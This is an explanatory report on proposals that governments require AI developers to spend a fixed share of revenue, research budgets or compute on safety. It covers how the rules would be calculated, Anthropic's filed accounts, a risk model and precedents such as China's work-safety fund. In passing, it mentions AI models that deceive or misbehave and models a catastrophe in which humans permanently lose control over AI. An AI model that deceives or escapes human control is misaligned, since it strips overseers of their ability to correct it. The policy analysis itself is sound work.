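# Could governments jointly require AI developers to spend a share of revenue on safety?

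## The proposals and the terms they use

A spending-share rule requires a company or government to spend at least a fixed percentage of some total on a named purpose. Governments have set such shares for their own spending, including on defence and foreign aid, and a few have imposed them on companies. Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). These would require frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models, to devote a set share of their resources to keeping those models from causing serious harm. The leading developers are in the United States and China and compete with one another, so a rule in one country would bind only some of them.

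Suppose the owners of a block of flats agree that at least 10% of each year's service charges must go on repairs. The service charges are the base, the total to which the percentage applies, and 10% is the rate. Money spent on mending the roof is qualifying spending, meaning spending that counts towards the 10%. If the managing agent records the gardener's wages as repairs, the owners meet their target without any extra repairs. This is relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending as qualifying spending without changing what anyone does. The owners could also pay their 10% to the town council, which would run a repair fund for the whole street. The payment would then be a levy, a charge that goes to a government or common fund rather than money the payer spends itself.

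### What the percentage applies to, and what it buys

The obvious bases for a required share are an AI developer's revenue, research budget and compute. Revenue is the money customers pay, which companies already count for tax. The research budget is what the company spends to develop AI, including salaries and chips. Compute is the chips and running time used to train, study and operate models, and its use is measured in chip-hours.

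The choice between revenue, development spending and compute as the base matters because the largest developers can spend more on AI than they earn. The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of AI, defines a "very large frontier developer" as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a company at both thresholds, a quarter of revenue would be $1.25 billion and a quarter of development spending would be $2.5 billion. A quarter of its compute could be stated in dollars only after someone priced the chips.

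Safety research is also distinct from security spending. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, such as studying a model's inner workings or testing whether it can help build a weapon. Security spending protects models, data and computers from theft, sabotage and attack. Developers already have commercial reasons to spend on security, since a stolen model is a lost asset, so a rule that counts both may give them credit for security spending they would have done anyway.

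Capability research is work meant to make models more powerful. Because it overlaps with safety research, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, rule out a perfect boundary between the two and prefer to count doubtful work as capability research.

### The proposals since 2023

The best-known proposal came from academics. In October 2023, a week before an international AI Safety Summit in Britain, a group including three winners of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing) and a Nobel laureate asked AI companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). Seven months later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) repeated the figure in the journal *Science*, applying it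 to the AI research and development budgets of "major tech companies and public funders".

They proposed the third because, by the estimates they cite, only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They give no calculation for the figure and say only that it is comparable to funding for capabilities. The money would pay for work that includes making models honest and robust, measuring dangerous abilities, reducing bias and defending society against misuse. They only "call on" companies to spend this share, although elsewhere in the same paper they want regulators to mandate incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

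Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a gentler measure in March 2025. According to Axios (2025), it asked Congress for a 25% tax credit on AI security research and responsible development for companies that spent more than in the previous year and published their findings. The 25% is the share of the spending that taxpayers would cover. A company that spent nothing on safety could do so legally but would not receive the credit. In its memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), ARI blamed commercial pressure for the shortfall in safety work and pointed to OpenAI, which had pledged 20% of its compute to safety in 2023 and disbanded the team responsible within a year.

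By 2026 the discussion had moved from money to compute and taken on a new aim, "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed, among other options, requiring each American company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. At least another 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes or be donated to outside safety nonprofits, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

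The group would begin with a safety floor of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misspent all of it on capability research, and would raise it once auditors had learned to run the scheme. It also suggests a pilot at 5–20%. Much of the proposal's effect would come from the money the floors divert from AI development. The group notes that the customer floor would slow development by itself, and that the safety floor would too if it were high enough.

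A similar slowdown is possible without a safety floor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research and letting the company decide how to use the rest. In their illustration, a company with no limit uses 66% of its compute for capability research, including a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. With the limit, it uses 20% for capability research and 51% for serving customers. A company could comply with such a limit by selling more, without doing any extra safety research.

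On 19 November 2026, two days after Dean and Larsen, the pseudonymous writer ptd tied the rate to model capability in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI risk debate takes place. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for AI models' general ability, and for a rising share after that. The strongest public model at the time of the post's main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.

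Both numbers are based on nuclear power. The post estimates that safety makes up at least 20–30% of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and it uses the midpoint, 25%. For the trigger, it compares the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, which caused $700 billion in damage, with a 2026 hack of the Binance cryptocurrency exchange, which caused $3–6 billion and which it calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. It assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Chernobyl was 117 to 233 times as costly as the hack, which is roughly seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those points to 169 gives 203 to 208.

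ptd calls the doubling assumption "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The 25% rate borrowed from nuclear plants is also a problem, because regulators required safety features such as containment buildings and backup cooling, not a set share of spending, and the percentage was largely a by-product. It is also a share of capital cost, which is a different base from running compute. The better argument for the proposal is political. ptd thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent, but concedes that 25% looks like "a bad joke" beside the stricter pacing plans, since it leaves the other 75% free for capability research.

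| Proposal | Base | Rate | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | AI research and development budget | At least one third for safety and ethical use | Call to large companies and public funders |
| AI Futures Project | All compute | At least 25% for published safety research, starting near 5%; at least 70% for customers | Government requirement |
| Dean and Larsen | All compute | Ceiling on capability research, 20% in their illustration | Public disclosure, with an outside auditor |
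| ptd | All compute | 25% for safety by 205 ECI points, rising afterwards | Company commitment or government pressure |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company has proposed compute allocation as a standard public measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of AI development.

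The 6% is a share of research compute, whereas the 25% proposals apply to all compute, including customers' use. In Dean and Larsen's unpaced example, research of every kind takes 68% of all compute. If Anthropic's compute were divided the same way, its safety work would take about 4% of the total, and a 25% floor would require a sixfold increase. One company's estimate for one week is weak evidence, but the gap is wide enough that these floors would probably change what developers do, provided developers could not meet them by relabelling other work as safety.

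No prominent proposal seems to base required safety spending on revenue. AI policy uses revenue mostly to decide which companies a law should cover. For example, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to Congress would apply to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. A rule that developers must spend a share of revenue on safety would therefore be new, though others have used its parts separately.

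### Where the law stands in December 2026

No law in force appears to require an AI developer to spend a fixed share of its revenue or other resources on safety. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not specify how much they must spend. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI rely on security assessments and algorithm registration, and also set no minimum spending.

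In Congress, three serious bills are on the table, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how hard they press:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, with government approval before any release of an advanced model.
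- The FRONTIER Act, now in a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make models meet government standards.

Hashim and colleagues mention no spending floor in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would let a federal body require companies to observe bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models", such as compute. But a bound on development is a ceiling, as in Dean and Larsen's plan, and it would not require companies to spend the freed resources on safety. Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

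The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines AI development spending as a single total that includes training, security and evaluation, and uses that total to decide which developers the bill covers. A law requiring developers to spend a share of revenue on safety would have to separate safety spending from the rest.

The executive branch and the industry have taken the same approach as Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for legislation, none of which sets a spending share: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

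The closest proposal to such a requirement is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that from July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could set a minimum amount of compute that developers must use for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads the same power as covering "safety and security", so security work might also count toward the minimum. The bill does not specify a rate.

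A separate part of the bill would cap the share of compute that developers can use for frontier research from April 2027, but the percentage is still blank. The cap would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. The fine for each violation and each day could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

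The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent checks on those reports would not be compulsory until October 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider too late. They still support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The state's attorney general is another sponsor. Mowshowitz quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who also support it, though one of them has doubts about fractional caps on compute. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so every figure in the bill could still change.

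### The case for a share, and the main objection

Supporters like shares partly because they are simple. The AI Futures Project calls compute allocations appealing because they are "quantitative and verifiable". An auditor can add up chip-hours, whereas an estimate of the danger a company poses rests on judgement. The group also argues that a percentage falls on every frontier company alike, so a government cannot easily use it to punish one it dislikes, and that a bribed official who overlooks a missed target is easier to catch than one who skews a risk assessment. The arithmetic is simple, but the group expects most research to mix safety with capability, which makes it much harder to settle how much compute counts as safety.

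A percentage requirement also keeps pace with the industry's growth. Bengio and colleagues estimate that investment in training the most advanced models triples each year. At that rate, a fixed sum that began as 25% of that investment would be about 8% a year later and under 3% the year after. A legislature that set a dollar amount would have to keep revising it.

Competition is another reason to require safety spending. Without research breakthroughs, Bengio and colleagues argue, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals "who are willing to take more risks". Developers in that position are tempted to cut safety work, since it rarely brings the next product forward. ARI cites reports that OpenAI rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. If every developer had to spend the same share of revenue on safety, none could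 gain an advantage by spending less. This holds only among companies the rule covers, which is why the argument leads so quickly to agreements between governments.

The main objection to a spending share is that it regulates effort rather than results. The owners of the flats can spend their 10% every year and still have a leaking roof. The AI Futures Project proposes compute floors but raises the same objection to them, because it considers the pace of development "an imperfect proxy" for risk. It would prefer a limit on the risk itself, with independent assessors checking that a company stays below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Unlike a spending share, this would give a company credit for choosing a safer but more expensive design or withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. The group adds that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time while models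 are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful.

In economic models such as Gan's (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extra safety compute greatly reduces risk. But Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers later danger, and the objectors want a developer to demonstrate that it does. Bengio and colleagues themselves admit that technical work may not solve the problems in time.

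Nobody can yet measure the results well, which is a problem for the objectors. Bengio and colleagues write that current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred limit on risk needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. It also worries that such a limit would reward keeping this month's risk low and do little for research that takes years to produce results, which a spending floor can protect. The objection is therefore strong against a share that replaces safety standards, but much weaker against one that funds the science those standards lack. Bengio and colleagues asked for both a third of research budgets and a duty on developers to demonstrate that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

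## How the sum is set and who pays it

A spending-share rule rests on one line of arithmetic. Let S be a developer's qualifying spending in a year, r the rate and R the base. The developer complies if

S ≥ r × R

Most of the public argument is about r, but the choice of R has a greater effect on who pays. Four hypothetical developers illustrate this. A large developer has $50 billion in revenue and a $40 billion research budget. A start-up has no revenue yet and a $3 billion research budget. A conglomerate has $400 billion in revenue, of which $20 billion comes from AI. A state laboratory sells nothing.

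| Invented developer | Owes at 5% of revenue | Owes at a third of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $2.5 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Start-up | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Conglomerate | $20 billion on all revenue, $1 billion on AI revenue | Depends on which research counts as AI |
| State laboratory | Nothing | A third of whatever budget its government reports |

If the charge is based on revenue, the start-up could spend $3 billion on a dangerous model and owe nothing. The state laboratory would create a bigger gap in any agreement between governments, because a government could move its most sensitive work into a body with no sales. The conglomerate could owe twenty times as much under one definition of AI revenue as under another, and the higher amount would equal everything it earns from AI. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether revenue from an advert shown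 beside an AI-written search answer counts as AI revenue.

A percentage of research spending also can't be compared directly with a percentage of revenue. A third of the large developer's research budget is $13.3 billion, or 26.7% of its revenue. That is more than five times what it would owe at 5% of revenue.

The base also affects a developer's incentives. If the base is revenue, every extra $100 of sales requires another $5 of safety spending, while compute that the developer keeps for its own capability research requires none. The rule would then slightly encourage capability research, the activity that worries its supporters most. Requiring a one-third share of the research budget would instead discourage it, because each extra $2 of capability research would require another $1 of safety research. This is a good reason to prefer research spending or compute as the base, even though revenue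 is easier to count.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned stock market listing, allows the formula to be tried on a real developer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on staff, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. At 5% of revenue, it would have owed $815 million for the six months.

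Profit would be a much worse base than revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports three results for the same half-year: a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes the company had issued. A rule based on profit would have required no safety spending under the first two measures and very little under the third.

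The company's research cost is harder to establish. Gan calculates from the registration statement that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the half-year. The other 73% or more, at least $6.5 billion, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all $6.5 billion went to research, a one-third share would be about $2.2 billion, or 13% of revenue.

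By an even rougher estimate, safety spending would be about $390 million, or 2.4% of revenue. That is 6% of the $6.5 billion, using the share that Anthropic estimated for safety work in one week in July. The calculation applies that week's share to the six months before it, treats free users' compute as research, and leaves out salaries. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the compute share does not measure its total safety effort.

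The missing salaries could determine whether a 5% rule has any effect. Anthropic would need about $425 million more to reach $815 million, and that shortfall is between 13% and 14% of its staff costs. If that share of its staff costs counted as safety spending, the company would already comply without changing anything.

Neither Franzen nor Nolan reports a figure for safety spending in the filing, and Gan, who uses the filing in detail, takes the safety share from a separate estimate Anthropic made in September. Anthropic may not have the figure. Gan quotes its statement that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" and notes that the 6% relies on best-effort labels. The cost of security work and the research portion of salaries are also missing.

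No other frontier developer seems to publish its safety spending in dollars either. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in figures collected by Gan that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but the estimates do not show safety separately. Outsiders therefore look at publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to judge from titles whether each company's research outputs concern safety, then estimates how the share changes over time. Because this method counts publications rather than spending, a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability research secret will look more focused on safety than it is.

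Because Anthropic is growing so quickly, the sum it would owe depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. A rule requiring 5% of current revenue would have required $815 million in the first half of 2026. Based on revenue from the same period a year earlier, which was $1.16 billion, the sum would have been $58 million. Even a fixed rate can become a heavier burden relative to compute spending. Five per cent of Anthropic's revenue equalled 2.5% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 9% a year later, because sales grew faster than compute costs.

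### How developers could shrink the base

If a company's required safety spending depends on its revenue, the company has a reason to make its revenue figure smaller and several ways to do so.

Suppose the large developer licenses its model to a foreign affiliate for $5 billion, and the affiliate sells access to customers for $50 billion. A 5% rule that counts only the parent's licence income would require $250 million in safety spending instead of $2.5 billion. The usual remedy is to count the whole group's worldwide revenue, but this can lead to disputes over one country taxing another's companies.

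Sales through partners create a less obvious version of the problem. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Patience (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic records such sales gross, meaning it counts the customer's full payment before the partner takes its cut. If the partners kept 20% (an invented figure), recording the sales net of that cut would take about $1.6 billion off the half-year's revenue and $80 million off what Anthropic owed at 5%, without any change in the business itself.

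A developer can also give its model away. Free use consumes compute and poses the same risks to the public as paid use, but adds nothing to revenue. This especially suits a conglomerate, which can fund the model from another business and earn its return through advertising or customer loyalty.

Bundling also makes AI revenue hard to measure. A company that adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription could attribute $3 or $15 of the price to AI. A regulator can compare that figure with the assistant's price when sold alone, but if the company never sells it alone, the regulator has to estimate.

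Basing the sum on a company's research budget would close some of these gaps but open others. The company could move engineers from the research department to a product team, or buy a finished model from a smaller supplier that the rule exempts. It also has some control over when costs are recorded. Franzen reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases involves about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A rule that counted the lease on signing would concentrate the cost in one year, while a rule that counted rent as it fell due would spread it at about $25 billion a year. The company would then have to say how much of the equipment was for research and how much was for customers.

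Many countries offer tax relief for research, so companies already have a reason to report a large research budget to the tax authorities. If a spending-share rule used the same figure, the loss of some tax relief would partly deter companies from understating their research to avoid safety spending.

Compute is the hardest base to hide, but an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. A developer could therefore meet a 25% floor in raw chip-hours by running its safety research on its oldest machines. Dean and Larsen would have companies log the chip type and hours of every workload and weight the chips accordingly. Even so, they think their basic method is "not sufficiently robust" and propose extra auditing measures. The rule would also have to account for idle machines, since Anthropic's contracts can oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use.

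None of these bases works well alone. A rule could require the larger of two sums, say 5% of revenue or 5% of the research budget. The start-up would then owe $150 million instead of nothing, and the large developer would still owe $2.5 billion. The state laboratory would owe 5% of its budget, but this would work only if other governments believed the budget it reported.

### Exemptions, rising rates, levies and tax credits

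Most proposals would exempt small developers, which have less money for compliance staff and mostly build weaker models. If a 5% rule began at $5 billion of revenue and applied to every dollar, a company earning $4.99 billion would owe nothing and a company earning $5 billion would owe $250 million. Some companies would keep their revenue just below the threshold to avoid the charge. Applying the rate only to revenue above $5 billion removes the jump, but it cuts the bill for a developer with $50 billion of revenue from $2.5 billion to $2.25 billion.

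Rates can rise with revenue, as they do in income tax. At 2% on the first $10 billion and 5% on the rest, the large developer would owe $2.2 billion, an average of 4.4%. Rising rates reward a company for splitting itself into smaller ones, so the rule must combine affiliates' revenue before applying the rates. Rates can also rise over time or with model capability, as the AI Futures Project and ptd each propose.

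A levy changes who spends the money, and the case for one depends on spillovers, which are benefits that go to people other than the one who pays. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers underfund safety research partly because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers. For example, if a company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, its rivals can use the method too.

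A rule that lets each company spend its own share raises total safety spending, but each company will still tend to choose safety work that helps its own products. A pooled fund could pay for work that helps everyone and avoid funding the same project five times.

The fund would also have problems. Much safety research needs access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute, which the developers control. A finance ministry might divert the money in a bad year unless the law reserved it for safety. Any flaw in how the law defined revenue would also affect the levy. At 5% of revenue, the four invented developers would together pay either $3.5 billion or $22.5 billion into the fund, depending on how the law treated the conglomerate.

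A tax on chips would cover some developers that a levy on revenue would miss. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, should fund safety research. A start-up with no sales would still pay such a tax, because it must buy chips. A state laboratory would pay only if it bought from a supplier that collected the tax.

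Trout proposes that governments require the few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have a reason to fund safety research and inspect its members, because fewer accidents would mean fewer claims. It could also charge a risky developer more than a careful one with the same revenue, whereas a flat percentage of revenue would charge both the same.

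This is attractive in principle, but someone would have to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout, of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risk to win customers and have encouraged box-ticking.

ARI's 25% tax credit for companies that raise their safety spending is the gentlest variant. A company would also have to maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. The memo is unclear on whether the 25% applies to all safety spending or only to the increase. If a company raised its safety spending from $400 million to $600 million, the credit would be $150 million on the first reading and $50 million on the second.

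A tax credit for increases in safety spending favors companies whose spending fluctuates. A company that alternates between $400 million and $600 million a year qualifies every second year, while one that spends $500 million every year never does, even though both spend the same amount over time. The credit may also be worth little to a loss-making company that owes no tax, unless the government pays it in cash. Since a company still bears at least three quarters of the cost, the credit will mostly encourage safety work that it was already close to doing.

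### Gan's model of who should pay

If developers must spend a share of their compute on safety, that compute has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options by modeling one AI developer through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can take over coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, 18 months later if nothing slows progress.

The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute used, so halving its share of compute cuts the pace to 71% of what it would otherwise be. The period lengthens from 18 months to only 22.1 because growing compute offsets part of the slowdown.

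Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half also has square-root returns. If s is the safety share, then

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds up learning by half.

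Danger rises with capability and has two components. One builds up each month that a capable model is running, and the other comes with each advance in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. The total danger over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H).

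Gan then allows a regulator to take a limited amount from customers, equal to about two months of the services they would have received during the period. This would fund a constant safety share of 14.8% of compute, up from 5%, and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Customers would still receive 35.2% of compute, and capability research would stay at 50%.

The lower figure of 51% requires a share that changes over time. The best schedule Gan tested starts with more than a third of compute in safety and steps down to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting high helps because safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less when compute is diverted from weaker models. A much simpler schedule, with about 26% of compute in safety at first and 5% later, reaches 52%. If the starting probability is 25%, the best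 schedule lowers it to 14%.

In Gan's model, safety compute does the most good in the early months of takeoff. This is awkward for proposals whose rates rise over time, such as ptd's and the AI Futures Project's, which starts with a low trial rate. The proposals and the model are compatible if the trial phase ends before takeoff begins, but that leaves little room for delay.

Gan's main cases do not include a flat 25% floor on safety spending, but the model gives results on either side of it. If the money came entirely from customers, the remaining risk would be between 41% and 58%, and customers would give up about a quarter of their services during the period.

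Taking the compute from capability research instead delays the end of the period by about three days per percentage point. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so each point removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release once it is finished.

Gan finds that taking compute from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they would receive more than 63.5% of compute after the period ends. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too. At this level of sacrifice, the choice makes little difference to the risk, which is 50% under the best schedule that also cuts research.

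A developer left to choose would probably take the compute for safety from what it sells to customers. In its filing, Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and reports more demand than it could supply. Gan infers that the company values research compute more than the sales it gives up. If so, a safety floor alone would not slow capability research. A government that wanted the compute to come from capability research would need to cap that research as well.

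### Which assumptions carry the result

The starting probabilities of 75% and 25% are Gan's assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% is a lower alternative. In both cases, the best schedule cuts the cumulative hazard by a little under half. The same proportional cut would reduce 10% to 5.3%. Anyone who accepts the rest of the model can roughly halve their own starting probability.

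The result depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, based on an interpretation of another judgement in the same worked example. Gan then varies this and other assumptions while keeping the underlying dangers fixed. The table compares a developer that keeps spending 5% on safety with one that spends a constant 14.5%, paid for by customers.

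| Assumption | Risk at 5% safety | Risk at 14.5% safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Safety work also speeds up capability | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Danger continues after the period | 99.98% | 99.3% |

Probabilities near 100% understate the benefit, so cumulative hazard is a fairer measure. The extra safety compute cuts this hazard by 37% in the baseline, 21% if safety research is half as productive and about 12% if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured that productivity. If present safety research works poorly on much stronger models, a spending share would help far less than the headline figures suggest.

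The assumption that danger ends with the period matters almost as much. Gan assumes this because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues and fades only as knowledge grows, catastrophe is close to certain with or without the extra compute.

By contrast, the square-root return on capability research matters only for who should pay. It does not affect the fall to 51%, because the customer-funded schedule leaves capability research unchanged. Gan's exponent is 0.5, and the answer on who should pay changes if the true value is below 0.31 or above 0.85. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model with an exponent of 0.45 on compute, which is between those limits.

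The starting division of compute is less certain. Gan finds that once capability research uses more than 64% of compute, it should contribute whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's accounts show at least 73% of compute going to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research should contribute. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be above or below 64%. The answer also depends on how much customers value extra AI services. If that value levels off faster than Gan assumes, taking compute from customers does them more harm, and research should contribute more.

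The model also has only one developer, whose compute the regulator can see and control. It represents a rival only by limiting any delay to 12 months, and Gan leaves agreements between countries to a companion paper. The model also assumes that the developer never relabels other work as safety work. Suppose a developer reported the required 14.8%, but five of those percentage points were ordinary product work. By Gan's formula, the gain in the speed of learning would fall from 36% to 20%, so relabelling a third of the safety compute would remove nearly half of the benefit.

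## What spending-share laws have done inside countries

Economists have studied how companies responded to a few national spending-share rules, and the table describes five of them. China's research tax cut rewards companies for spending a set share of sales on research rather than requiring them to, but studies of it provide the best evidence on companies relabelling other spending as research.

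| Rule | Base | Rate | Qualifying spending | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, work-safety fund | Last year's revenue in most covered industries | From 0.05% to 5%, lower for larger companies | Safety equipment, training, inspections, insurance | Orders to correct, then legal penalties |
| South Korea, financial security | Technology budget | 7% | Information security | It had to publish its reasons |
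| United States, health insurance | Premiums | 80% or 85% | Medical claims and work to improve care | It pays rebates to customers |
| India, social responsibility | Average profit over three years | 2% | Education, health, environment and much else | At first, it had to explain why |
| China, research tax cut | Sales | 3%, 4% or 6% | Research and development | It pays the normal tax rate |

The United States and China are both in the table, so telling private companies what share of their revenue to spend would not be wholly new for either government.

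### A safety share of revenue in China

China has the closest precedent to a safety-spending rule for AI. Companies in twelve industries, from coal mining to fireworks, must set money aside and spend it only on safety. In November 2022, the finance and emergency management ministries replaced the 2012 rules with the current ones, *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法* (roughly "measures for setting aside and using company work-safety funds").

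The amount is calculated differently in different industries. Coal mines owe from 5 yuan per tonne at an opencast mine to 50 yuan per tonne at an underground mine prone to bursts of gas or rock. Builders owe between 1.5% and 3.5% of a project's cost. Most other industries owe a share of the previous year's revenue, at a rate that falls as revenue rises. The table applies the rates for hazardous goods to a hypothetical chemical company with revenue of 2 billion yuan.

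| Slice of last year's revenue | Rate | Sum owed |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 million yuan | 4.5% | 450,000 yuan |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.25% | 2,025,000 yuan |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.55% | 4,950,000 yuan |
| Above 1 billion | 0.2% | 2,000,000 yuan |

The company would owe 9.425 million yuan, or 0.47% of its revenue, in twelve monthly instalments. A workshop with revenue of 10 million yuan would owe 4.5%. One listed company's internal finance policy, *安全生产费用财务管理办法* (2023), applies these bands to its lithium-salt business.

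These rates are far below anything proposed for AI. On the hazardous-goods scale, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe about 0.2%, or $100 million, compared with $2.5 billion at a flat 5%. The highest rate on large revenues, for fireworks makers, is only 2.5%. Lowering the rate as revenue grows makes sense if a small plant needs much the same alarms and sprinklers as a large one, but it would be hard to defend for AI, where the largest developers tend to build the most capable models.

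The list of qualifying spending is long. It includes protective equipment, hazard monitoring, rescue teams, training, outside inspections, new safety technology and liability insurance. It ends with "other spending directly related to work safety", which leaves room for argument. Two exclusions make relabelling harder:

- Companies can't count their own employees' wages or benefits, although they can count rewards to workers who report hazards.
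- They can't count the safety equipment that a new plant must have when it opens, because other rules already require it.

Excluding wages would stop an AI developer from meeting its target by counting existing salaries as safety spending, but it would also exclude the pay of genuine safety researchers. An AI developer does much of its safety work with its own employees and chips, whereas a chemical plant can buy most of its safety from suppliers, with an invoice for each item.

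The Chinese rules also address some problems in defining revenue. A company with several covered businesses must apply each one's rate separately. If it can't separate their accounts, it applies the rate for its largest business to their combined revenue. Divisions that sell to one another can deduct those internal purchases, so the same revenue isn't counted twice. An AI rule could borrow both provisions, although neither would determine how much of an office software subscription is AI revenue.

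The obligation is weaker than a spending requirement because companies can carry unspent money forward. They stop adding to the fund once it holds three times the previous year's sum. A company that uses less than 60% of a year's sum must disclose this and send the authorities an explanation that its board or shareholders have reviewed. The invented chemical company would have to do so if it used less than 5.655 million yuan. Companies that break the rules face an order to correct the problem and penalties under the work-safety and accounting laws. Inspectors of building firms use a form, attached to a 2023 reprint of *企业安全生产费用提取和使用管理办法*, to record how much money was due, set aside, properly used and misused.

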